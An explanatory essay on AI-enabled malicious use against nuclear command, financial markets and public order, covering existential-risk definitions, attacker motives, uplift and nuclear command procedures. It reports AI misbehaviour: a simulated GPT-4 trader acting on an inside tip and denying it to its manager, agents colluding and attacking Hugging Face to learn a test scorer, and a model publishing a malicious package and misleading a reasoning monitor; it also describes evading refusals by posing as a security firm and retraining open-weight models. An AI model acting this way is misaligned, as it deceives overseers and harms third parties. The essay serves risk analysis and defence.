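# Malicious use of AI against nuclear command, financial markets and public order

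## What malicious use is and what existential scale means

Malicious use of artificial intelligence means that a person, group or state uses an AI system with intent to harm. Many known cases are ordinary crimes, such as a fraudster cloning a relative's voice to beg for money or a blackmailer faking an intimate picture. Researchers have also worried about much bigger targets, including the systems governments use to control nuclear weapons, financial markets (where computer programs do much of the trading) and public order (which false messages can upset). The most serious fear is that an attack on one of these could help to ruin humanity for good. Judging that fear requires defining "malicious use" and "existential", since people use both terms loosely.

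An invented case for each target shows what is at issue.

Two nuclear-armed neighbours have mobilised over a disputed border. A militant group that wants them to fight breaks into one country's radar warning network and makes a false missile launch appear on the screens. The officers who see it have minutes to advise their president. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, help leaders decide how to respond and carry orders to nuclear forces.

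In a hypothetical attack, a hostile intelligence service releases a faked video in which a central banker announces that a large bank cannot pay its debts. Trading programs pick up the headlines and sell within a second, and other programs sell in response to the falling prices. The firms that usually stand ready to buy stop buying, and for twenty minutes hardly anybody can sell except at an absurdly low price.

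In a city where two religious communities have fought before, a child goes missing. That night, a hundred thousand people each get a different message about it. A mother reads about a child at her daughter's school, and a young man reads that his neighbours think he is a coward. By morning, crowds have gathered in the streets.

### Malicious use and its neighbours

If the false missile warning had come from software that mistook a meteor for a missile, rather than from militants, it would have been an accident, because the system behaved in a way nobody intended. Harm can also arise without a false alarm. Suppose each side has AI good enough to find the other's hidden missiles and submarines. Both governments would fear that their weapons would not survive a first strike, and in a crisis both would feel pressure to shoot early. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses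 nearly this example to explain structural risk, which is harm that comes from the way a technology changes incentives and competition, without any malfunction or intent to cause it. Its historical parallel is the European railways of 1914, which worked properly and were not misused, but whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered.

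Zwetsloot and Dafoe also tell the cases apart by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A risk counts as misuse if stopping one malicious person would have removed most of the danger, and as an accident if a more careful engineer would have done so. It is structural if the danger would have stayed about the same whoever behaved better. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

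Real events often fall under more than one heading. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They had done so because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. So the accident had a structural cause, as malicious acts do too. For example, the militants' false warning is dangerous mainly because two armies have already mobilised.

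That leaves harm from an AI system acting on aims of its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the causes of AI catastrophe into intentional, structural, accidental and internal ones, and calls this internal kind rogue AI. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) describes a laboratory case that comes close to it. Researchers set up GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, as a stock trader in a simulation, gave it an inside tip and warned it that trading on the tip would be illegal. As the pressure to make a profit rose, it traded on the tip anyway and then denied this to its simulated manager. No human wanted a crime, but people had set the goal of making a profit, so the AI was only partly acting on aims of its own. Malicious use and rogue AI can also overlap when someone deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent. *An Overview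 of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts this as malicious use, and a person does intend the harm at the start, whatever the system does afterwards.

Intention is the difficult part of the definition. A trader might hand a large sale to an AI program that sells so fast it sets off a crash, though she wanted only a profit. If she had no reason to think the sale could break the market, the crash was an accident. If any of fifty rival firms would have sold in the same way a week later, it was mainly structural. Similarly, Eisenpress lists the flash crash of 2010, a very fast fall in American share prices, under systemic risks because nobody on Wall Street wanted the market to fall. If the trader knew the danger and went ahead, she was reckless, and a regulator may punish her severely, but her plan did not depend on anyone else losing money. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident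 vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent, unintended harm between accident and misuse, which seems right for this case.

Suppose the same trader turns to order spoofing, where she misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders she intends to cancel. She makes money only if they trade on that mistake, so she intends harm as a means, though not as an end, and that is enough for malicious use. It is still malicious use if the resulting crash is far bigger than anything she had in mind.

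A state that plants false intelligence is a harder case, because the result may be so far from what it wants. Suppose its intelligence service uses AI to forge intercepted messages suggesting to a rival that an ally is about to change sides. The service wants only to break the alliance, but the forgery starts a war. By the trader's test this is malicious use, since the service planned the deception and the damage to the alliance, even though it did not expect the war. A catalytic war is one between two states that a third party deliberately sets off, so this war does not qualify. A government looking for a culprit with a motive for war would therefore miss the state responsible.

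### The report of 2018 and what came of it

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published that February by 26 researchers from universities, think tanks, civil-society groups and companies, including OpenAI. It defines malicious use "loosely", as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. The definition counts harm from the victim's point of view, so it includes acts that may be justified, such as a state deceiving an enemy in self-defence. The paper excludes structural risks, such as competition that drives developers to neglect safety and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act ever faster, though it describes them as urgent.

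Brundage and colleagues divide the threats into three domains. Digital security concerns computer systems and the people who use them. Physical security concerns attacks with or on drones, robots and vehicles. Political security concerns a society's ability to hold truthful debates and govern itself. A break-in at a nuclear warning network belongs to the digital domain, and the messages about the missing child belong to the political one. None of their scenarios is an attack on financial markets.

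They argue that AI expands existing threats because a trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can repeat the task many times. As a result, more people can carry out a given attack, those who already could can do so more often, and victims who were not worth the effort before become worth attacking. Anonymity may add to this, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden and never sees the victim may be more willing to attack.

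AI also introduces new threats. Some involve tasks that hardly anybody can do, such as imitating a stranger's voice, or that no team of people could do, such as steering every drone in a large swarm. Others exploit weaknesses that only AI systems have. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants.

Last, AI changes the typical character of threats. The report predicted that attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. Phishing, which means tricking people into giving up money or passwords, shows why. Generic phishing messages go out in huge numbers and nearly always fail. Spear phishing, in which the attacker studies one victim and tailors the message to them, works much better but takes skilled labour. Attackers have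 therefore had to choose between reaching many people and fooling the ones they reach. An AI system that does the research and writing greatly reduces this trade-off, and it could save the same labour for someone trying to start a riot.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its forecasts could be checked by 2026. It identified no publicly documented AI-based attacks. By 2026 criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. Fraudsters had used cloned voices and faked video to get executives to authorise transfers of millions, though the 2018 report had mentioned an impostor on a video call only as something that might come "eventually". In one test,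 listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Personalised political manipulation had developed more slowly. There were documented cases at the start of 2026, but it was not yet widespread.

The expansion of existing threats has the best support. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), one of a series of reports on abuse of the company's models, finds that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages of an operation. This looks like familiar kinds of attack carried out with better tools. But the fact that attackers used AI does not establish its uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do with the other tools available. A company's reports may also miss attackers who run openly available models on private computers.

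Brundage and colleagues argue that the organisations with the most to lose will be the first to adopt good defences, so the most massive kind of harm, such as an attack on facilities for weapons of mass destruction, is also the least likely. This is reasonable for break-ins, though it depends on governments actually buying the defences, and they add that the risk will depend on whether attack or defence develops faster. The argument is weaker for deception, because they expect in the same report that people will be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from intrusion. An attacker could influence nuclear command by deceiving a president with a forgery, and network security would not prevent that.

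### What counts as existential

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens to end intelligent life that originated on Earth prematurely, or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing into something worth having. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*).

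Neither of them simply means extinction, for two reasons. First, the extinction has to be premature. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because the universe will become unable to support life, and that an extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Second, humanity could survive and still lose nearly everything it might have become. Ord described two such outcomes in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a disaster destroys civilisation and damages the environment so badly that people can never rebuild and remain foragers forever. In the other, which he calls a world in chains, a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole earth and nobody can ever escape its rule.

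Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person, through a region and the whole living population, to nearly all future generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable, through endurable, to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss in quality of life. Existential risks are crushing and affect nearly all future generations. A global catastrophe brings death or damage on a world scale, but recovery remains possible. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* makes the same distinction, defining a risk as "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it annihilates or irreversibly cripples them.

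The gap between a very large catastrophe and an existential one is larger than it sounds. Bostrom notes that the world wars and the Spanish flu hardly show on a graph of world population over the last century. He also quotes Derek Parfit's thought experiment comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because the survivors of a 99% war could have descendants for perhaps a billion years. The distinction is useful even to people who don't share Parfit's ranking. A war that killed 99% of humanity would be the worst event in history, but whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors and their descendants could do next.

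Bostrom thinks a civilisation in complete collapse would probably rebuild eventually, even after a global thermonuclear war, and says that anyone who claims otherwise must explain why recovery would not occur. A death toll, however large, does not explain this.

Some events raise existential risk without being able to cause an existential catastrophe themselves. Ord calls them risk factors, and his main example is war between great powers. He told Fitch that ruling out such a war for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the total existential risk. The figure is a philosopher's rough judgement, and he gave no calculation for it in the interview. The idea is sound without the figure, because a world at war or deep in mutual suspicion is worse at handling the next danger.

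### Five conditions

For an attack with AI to cause an existential catastrophe, five things must all be true.

1. Intent: someone wants to do harm with an AI system.
2. Capability: that person, group or state can carry out the attack.
3. Failure of the target: the safeguards, human and technical, do not stop it.
4. Spread: the damage goes beyond the target until it reaches humanity as a whole.
5. Permanence: humanity never recovers.

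If any one of them is false, the attack falls short of existential scale. That doesn't rule out other causes of an existential catastrophe. A war started by a faulty sensor, for example, could reach that scale without any malicious intent.

Sabotage of a power grid, even without AI, shows how the conditions work. In this example, saboteurs black out a region of three million people in January. They have intent because they meant to do it, and capability because they had the tools and access. The target fails because the grid's protective equipment and operators don't contain the damage. The harm spreads as pipes freeze, hospitals run short of generator fuel and some people die of cold. But operators in neighbouring regions disconnect their own grids in time and keep the lights on, and crews, spare parts and food arrive from there, so the harm stops well short of all humanity. It isn't permanent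 either, since engineers restore most of the supply within days, and the rest of the world could make replacement equipment even if some of it took a year. Anyone claiming that such an attack could become an existential catastrophe would have to explain how nearly every grid on earth failed at once and why nobody was ever able to rebuild them.

Intent here means intent to harm, and an attacker need not want anything close to the end of humanity. The forgers who wanted only to break an alliance meet this condition. By contrast, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Its members released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The harm stayed local because the cult lacked the capability to do more, and an attacker with a modest motive could quite possibly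 cause something much worse.

"Failure of the target" also includes cases where a system works as designed but does what its owners would not have wanted had they known the facts. A nuclear command system would fail in this sense if the president ordered a launch because of a forged recording, even if every sensor, cable and computer worked to specification and the officers followed their procedures.

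The probability of the catastrophe is the probability of intent, times the probability of capability given intent, and so on through the five conditions, where each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If every factor were one in ten, the result would be one in 100,000. This assumption matters because an attacker who can fake a missile warning will probably wait for a crisis, when the fake is most likely to be believed and a launch is most likely to grow into a general war. An estimate that uses the chance of spread on ordinary days will therefore be too low.

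An estimate built from a long chain of small probabilities can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong, a problem Bostrom discusses for risk estimates in general. Suppose an analyst arrives at one in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a hidden mistake and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from the possible mistake. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that it is safer to use the conditions to find where a scenario would fail than to calculate how likely it is.

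AI can plausibly help an attacker gain capability and get past the target's safeguards. It is much less clear how it would help with permanence, which depends on such things as the climate, the soil and what the survivors still know how to do. An attack that met every condition except permanence would still be a global catastrophe, and the damage could raise the risk of another. The five conditions also describe one attack at a time. Some writers think the greater danger is accumulative, with many smaller harms weakening society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. In that case, no single attack would have to meet all five conditions.

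## Who could mount such attacks and what AI gives them

Few actors have had both the intent and the capability, the first two of the five conditions, to carry out the biggest attacks. Breaking into a well-guarded network used to take a trained team months of work, and the governments that could pay for such teams also had cities, armies and trade that an enemy could hit in return. If AI makes the skill cheap, people with much less to lose could acquire it.

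### Who might want to attack

Nuclear-armed states have the most capability. In peacetime they mostly want secrets and hidden access to enemy systems that they could use in a war. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber defence agency, thinks it highly likely that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The agency also accuses Russia of sustained attempts to get into British military networks. Both governments have denied similar accusations. An enemy's nuclear command is the target that best suits a nuclear-armed state, because such a state has the forces to exploit a blinded opponent. It is also the most dangerous target, because the victim may read an intrusion as the start of a first strike. Stirring up unrest abroad carries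 much less risk of retaliation.

States without nuclear weapons often want to hurt a stronger enemy without provoking an invasion, and attacks on markets and public order suit that purpose. The threat of retaliation deters these states less once a war has begun. Combs (2026) reports in *FBI working with private sector and US allies* that Iran-backed cyberattacks on the United States rose sharply after the US and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and that hacks linked to Iran affected American water systems.

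Criminal groups want money and fear arrest. They can profit from manipulating a market price or blackmailing a bank, but probably not from a crash that closes the exchange. They have nothing to gain from a nuclear war, but some of them sell stolen passwords to anyone who pays, including people planning more harmful attacks.

Terrorists usually have a political aim, and prison does little to deter people who are ready to die for it. The prospect of failure may deter them more, since a failed attack can lose them members and expose the rest. Public order is their easiest target, though a group that hoped to gain from a war between two states might try to deceive a nuclear command. An apocalyptic group wants the destruction itself, so fear of the consequences does not deter it.

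Lone individuals act out of grudges, conviction or a wish for attention, and the fear of arrest stops many of them. Few could get near a nuclear network, but one person can publish a false report that moves a share price or incites a crowd to attack its neighbours. Insiders already have a pass, a password and their colleagues' trust, so their natural targets are nuclear command and trading firms. They may act for money, out of resentment or under blackmail. The main deterrent for them is that investigators would have a short list of suspects. AI adds little to an insider's access, though it could explain a system that the insider has never operated.

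### Having something to lose

The actors most able to mount such attacks usually have the most to lose, because attacks on this scale take money, staff and a safe place to work, all of which an enemy can destroy. A state that set off a nuclear war might be among its victims, and one that wrecked the world's markets would wreck its own savings and exports too.

Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, looks like an exception. It had trained scientists and a great deal of money, and the threat of punishment did not restrain it. Fear of the state helped bring on the attack, which its leaders ordered in the hope of disrupting a police raid they expected. But the cult's attempts at biological weapons failed. Its main difficulty was making physical things in secret, and an AI model can help with only part of that work. Attacks on computer networks, markets or public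 opinion consist mostly of code and words, so AI would probably be more useful to a group with Aum's aims there.

North Korea, a nuclear state, repeatedly attacks the financial system. In 2016 hackers whom American prosecutors linked to North Korea tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. The FBI blamed the country for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Sanctions have left it little foreign trade to lose, and nobody is likely to start a war with a nuclear power over stolen money. But these were thefts, and thieves need working markets to turn what they steal into something useful. Having a lot to lose seems to make a state's attacks less destructive without stopping them. The head of the NCSC attributes three quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, according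 to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, and none of those attacks has started a war.

This restraint could fail if a government expected to fall anyway or was sure nobody could trace the attack. It would also matter less if the capability to attack were no longer expensive. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* says international norms are part of the reason no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and warns that fast AI progress could lower the barriers to devastating new weapons. Norms among a few governments would do little to restrain a small group that suddenly gained capabilities only governments had before.

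### Measuring what AI adds

Uplift is the extra help that AI gives an attacker over the other tools available. Researchers measure it by comparing similar people doing the same task with and without AI. Suppose forty amateurs each try to break into the same practice network within a day. Half have a search engine and free hacking tools, and the other half also have an AI model. If two of the first twenty succeed and nine of the second, the estimated uplift is 35 percentage points, though chance can affect the result considerably in groups this small. Comparing the AI users with amateurs who had no tools at all would credit AI with help that a search engine already gives.

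How much AI helps depends on who the attacker is. Professional hackers might all succeed without it, in which case a researcher measuring its benefit would have to compare how long they took or how many networks they broke into. In early 2024 the NCSC predicted that less skilled attackers would benefit most (Help Net Security, *AI expected to increase volume, impact of cyberattacks*, 2024). At the time, it thought more advanced work, such as finding new software flaws and moving through a network after the first break-in, still required a skilled human.

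That last judgement is out of date, but the best-known evidence from 2026 comes from models working alone and from investigations of real attacks, and neither includes a comparison group.

### What models have done in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Experts had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and had deliberately left no way in. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its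 completed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The models had advantages that a real attacker would lack. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems more directly than its builders intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

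Zero Energy is evidence of what the models can do, but AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. The results do put a rough bound on that help. If a model can do the whole job for $168, an amateur with the same model and no safeguards would need to do little more than ask, and on a network like this one would go from almost certain failure to likely success. A state team that could have got in anyway would mainly gain speed and the ability to attack many networks at once.

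In July 2026 AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running a test in which each agent had to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work for the independent AI evaluator METR, describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic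 scorer worked.

No person wanted Hugging Face attacked, so this was not malicious use. But it shows that hundreds of agents can organise an attack that lasts for days, and a malicious person might want to launch one deliberately. An outsider would have struggled to repeat it in July, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on its own computers, and some of them ran on an unreleased model.

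Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 also show capability without malicious use. Its Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured and gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had too readily explained away signs that their environment was real.

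Models from Google and Meta also broke into real systems during tests that summer. Martin (2026) points out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the companies' cases the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords. The break-ins are therefore evidence of weak ordinary computer security as much as of the models' abilities.

### What attackers have done with them

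Malicious use is also well documented. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for spying. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

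Much less skilled attackers have benefited too. Security researchers at Amazon Web Services traced a campaign against firewalls in many countries to an attacker who had carelessly left AI-written attack plans and details of the victims on a publicly accessible server. The researchers compare the operation to an assembly line that lets less skilled workers produce at scale. The fact that such a clumsy attacker reached so many countries suggests that AI made a real difference, though nobody knows what the attacker would have managed without it.

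In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents together with hacking software originally meant for testing defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that the tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but also that they bring "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true because the uplift is in speed, thoroughness and cost. A person might give up after trying the twenty most likely ways into a company, while an agent can try thousands for very little money. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

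The agency's annual figures do not capture the rise, because the year they cover ended on 31 August, just before it began. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the year's total as 1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant.

The FBI has described the same trend. In a notice that November, it said that criminals and state-backed hackers were using an AI tool called Artex, which can take an attacker from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One of the attacks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at a South Korean financial institution, according to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*. On 5 December, the FBI warned the public of campaigns since at least October that used AI to automate much of the work of attacking infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Hindustan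 Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* adds that American officials suspect Chinese hackers of using Artex to enter an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database. China rejects the allegation, and US agencies have not publicly confirmed it.

It can be hard to establish whether attackers used AI. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. The investigation was still under way, and the government had not named the tools or the culprit. Some of the department's online services went down, but regular benefit payments continued.

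A growing number of people are using AI to carry out attacks. They have mostly stolen data, interrupted services and gained footholds in networks. These results fall far short of stopping a stock exchange or putting a false missile on a warning screen.

### Barriers at the model, and ways round them

AI companies try to stop attackers before they reach a target. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. They also monitor accounts, because a series of innocent-looking requests can add up to an attack, and close the accounts they catch being misused. A company can also give the public a version with strong safeguards and keep a less restricted one for vetted organisations, such as firms that test their clients' defences.

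These measures work to some extent. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. However, an experimental monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

Attackers can deliberately exploit the same weakness. Whether a model should refuse depends on the situation, and the model often has only the user's account of it. The Chinese group got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm testing defences. Real security firms make very similar requests, so a model that refused them all would be useless to defenders. Anthropic caught the group and shut it out, but only after the attacks had begun.

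Attackers can also get around an AI company's controls by using somebody else's account. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers, who sell access to models without permission. The AI company then sees the reseller's account and may not be able to tell which customer made a request.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Their developers publish the model's files, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy that no company can monitor and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers already adapt and retrain such models for their own purposes. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and AISI thinks open models with abilities similar to those it saw in Zero Energy could appear in 2027.

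Restrictions on the best models therefore delay attackers, probably by months rather than years. The most capable states may not need to wait, since the NCSC judged in 2025 that they had the resources to build their own offensive models, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The delay mainly holds back amateurs and small groups. The threat of retaliation restrains them least, so even a short delay is useful if defenders use the time well.

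### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code for flaws before it sells the product, with full access to the code and no need to hide. When it fixes a flaw, it protects every customer who installs the fix. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, and in late September Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise.

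Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. An attacker's program can clearly tell whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no equally clear sign of success, and they experiment on systems that people are using. A hasty fix can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack would. So a human has to approve each risky step and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down however good their AI is.

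His argument is convincing about the present, though part of it could weaken as automated defence becomes more reliable. The delay between discovering a flaw and removing it from every machine may remain a problem for longer. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and to take old systems offline if they cannot maintain them properly. This is feasible for a large bank with modern software and a night shift, but much harder for a power company whose control equipment was built before internet connections were considered. Equal access to AI could therefore make the bank safer and the power company more exposed.

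## How an intruder could make nuclear command fail

Much of the American nuclear command system dates from the 1960s, and engineers are only now replacing many of its analogue parts with digital ones, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The old equipment offers some protection because it has few connections through which an intruder could enter. The system must be ready every minute, for decades, to carry out a single order, and it must ignore anything that merely looks like that order.

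Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order, a requirement specialists call the always/never rule. The two demands conflict. An extra code on a weapon makes it harder for a thief or a mutinous crew to use, but it also gives a genuine order one more way to fail. An intruder could cause a launch that nobody ordered, which could start a war, or make it doubtful that the force would respond, which could tempt an enemy to strike first. Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, tie deterrence to a credible guarantee that American forces can strike under any circumstances.

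### From a warning to a weapon

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. The retired general Jack Shanahan lists them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), roughly as follows.

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world.
- Planning: preparing and revising the options for using the weapons.
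- Decision making: reviewing the situation and consulting on whether to use them.
- Force direction: carrying out the decision, including a decision to stop an attack or disable weapons.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the United States uses 250 separate systems for nuclear command. They are on the ground, in aircraft and in orbit, and several branches of the military share responsibility for them.

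A launch order would pass through most of the functions in less than half an hour. If somebody fired long-range missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would probably detect the heat first, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England would then detect the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes a system centred on Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado that collates both kinds of readings. The military wants two sensors that use different physical principles to report the same event, so that nobody mistakes a fault in one kind of sensor for an attack. Missiles from another continent leave 15 to 30 minutes of warning, while those from a submarine may leave only a few minutes.

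Officers assess the warning in a conference over secure lines. If they judge it credible, they hold further conferences with the president, the defence secretary and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Only the president can order a strike. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase that holds the war plans and secure communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. He then picks an option that planners have prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis.

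The Pentagon's command centre turns the president's choice into a short encrypted order called the emergency action message. It sends the message by several routes at once, including ordinary radio, satellites and aircraft. The aircraft trail long antennas that transmit very low frequency signals, which can reach submarines under water. Crews check the message against sealed codes that they received beforehand and keep in a safe, and they act only if the two match.

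People and locks provide the remaining checks. Under the two-person rule, two authorised operators must each confirm the order and act on it. The military also splits knowledge so that no one knows enough to complete a critical step alone. Most American weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps the weapon from arming without the right code. Nobody can recall a missile once it has left its silo, though bombers can turn back.

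Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, sorts nuclear safeguards by what they guard against. Authentication codes protect the integrity of command by ensuring that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force one compromised post can reach. Other safeguards guard against unsound orders, as when an officer refuses an illegal one. Torges notes that leaders often resist this last kind because it constrains them.

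Other nuclear states have resolved the conflict between "always" and "never" differently. The British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if they lose all communications. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Bruce Blair (2014), a former American launch officer who became a leading critic of launch procedures, writes that successive American presidents during the Cold War gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders refused to delegate in this way. They instead built deep bunkers and a "dead hand" that automated retaliation, so an enemy could not have counted on preventing it by cutting Moscow off from its forces.

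### Launching a weapon without an order

An intruder who wanted an unauthorised launch would have to defeat several different kinds of protection. The crews would have to receive a message with valid authentication, the unlock codes would have to be right, and two people at each post would have to believe the order and act on it. An intruder who bypassed the crews would have to reach the weapon's own controls and would still need the codes. An insider could help with some of this, but knowledge is split among people so that no single insider can supply everything needed.

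In Gulf News' *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, a reprint of a New York Times article, Blair describes a flaw in the protections that he learned about from military officials. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon found that outsiders could have gained control of a naval transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Controlling the transmitter would not have given them the codes, but the Navy evidently did not want to rely on the codes alone. It changed its procedures so that submarine crews would no longer accept an unexpected launch order unless a second source confirmed it.

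Specialists mostly consider this failure unlikely. Blair is more worried than most, but in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* he calls it a "remote, worst-case scenario" and acknowledges that the Pentagon dismisses it. An expert interviewed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear danger, considers the risk from terrorists real, but thinks they could more easily provoke or deepen a crisis and are more likely to do so. He thinks states are much more likely to try to disable an opponent's weapons than to set them off.

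That fits their motives, since a government has little reason to launch its enemy's missiles, except perhaps at a third country. Blair asks whether a foreign agent could launch one country's missiles at another, which would be the purest form of catalytic war, and answers that we don't know. None of these specialists offers a probability, and the details needed to calculate one are secret.

### Blocking or delaying an order

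Stopping an order is easier at any one point than forging one, because an intruder needs no codes to jam a radio or crash a computer. Stopping it overall may still be very hard, because the intruder has to block nearly every route to nearly every part of the force when the order goes out.

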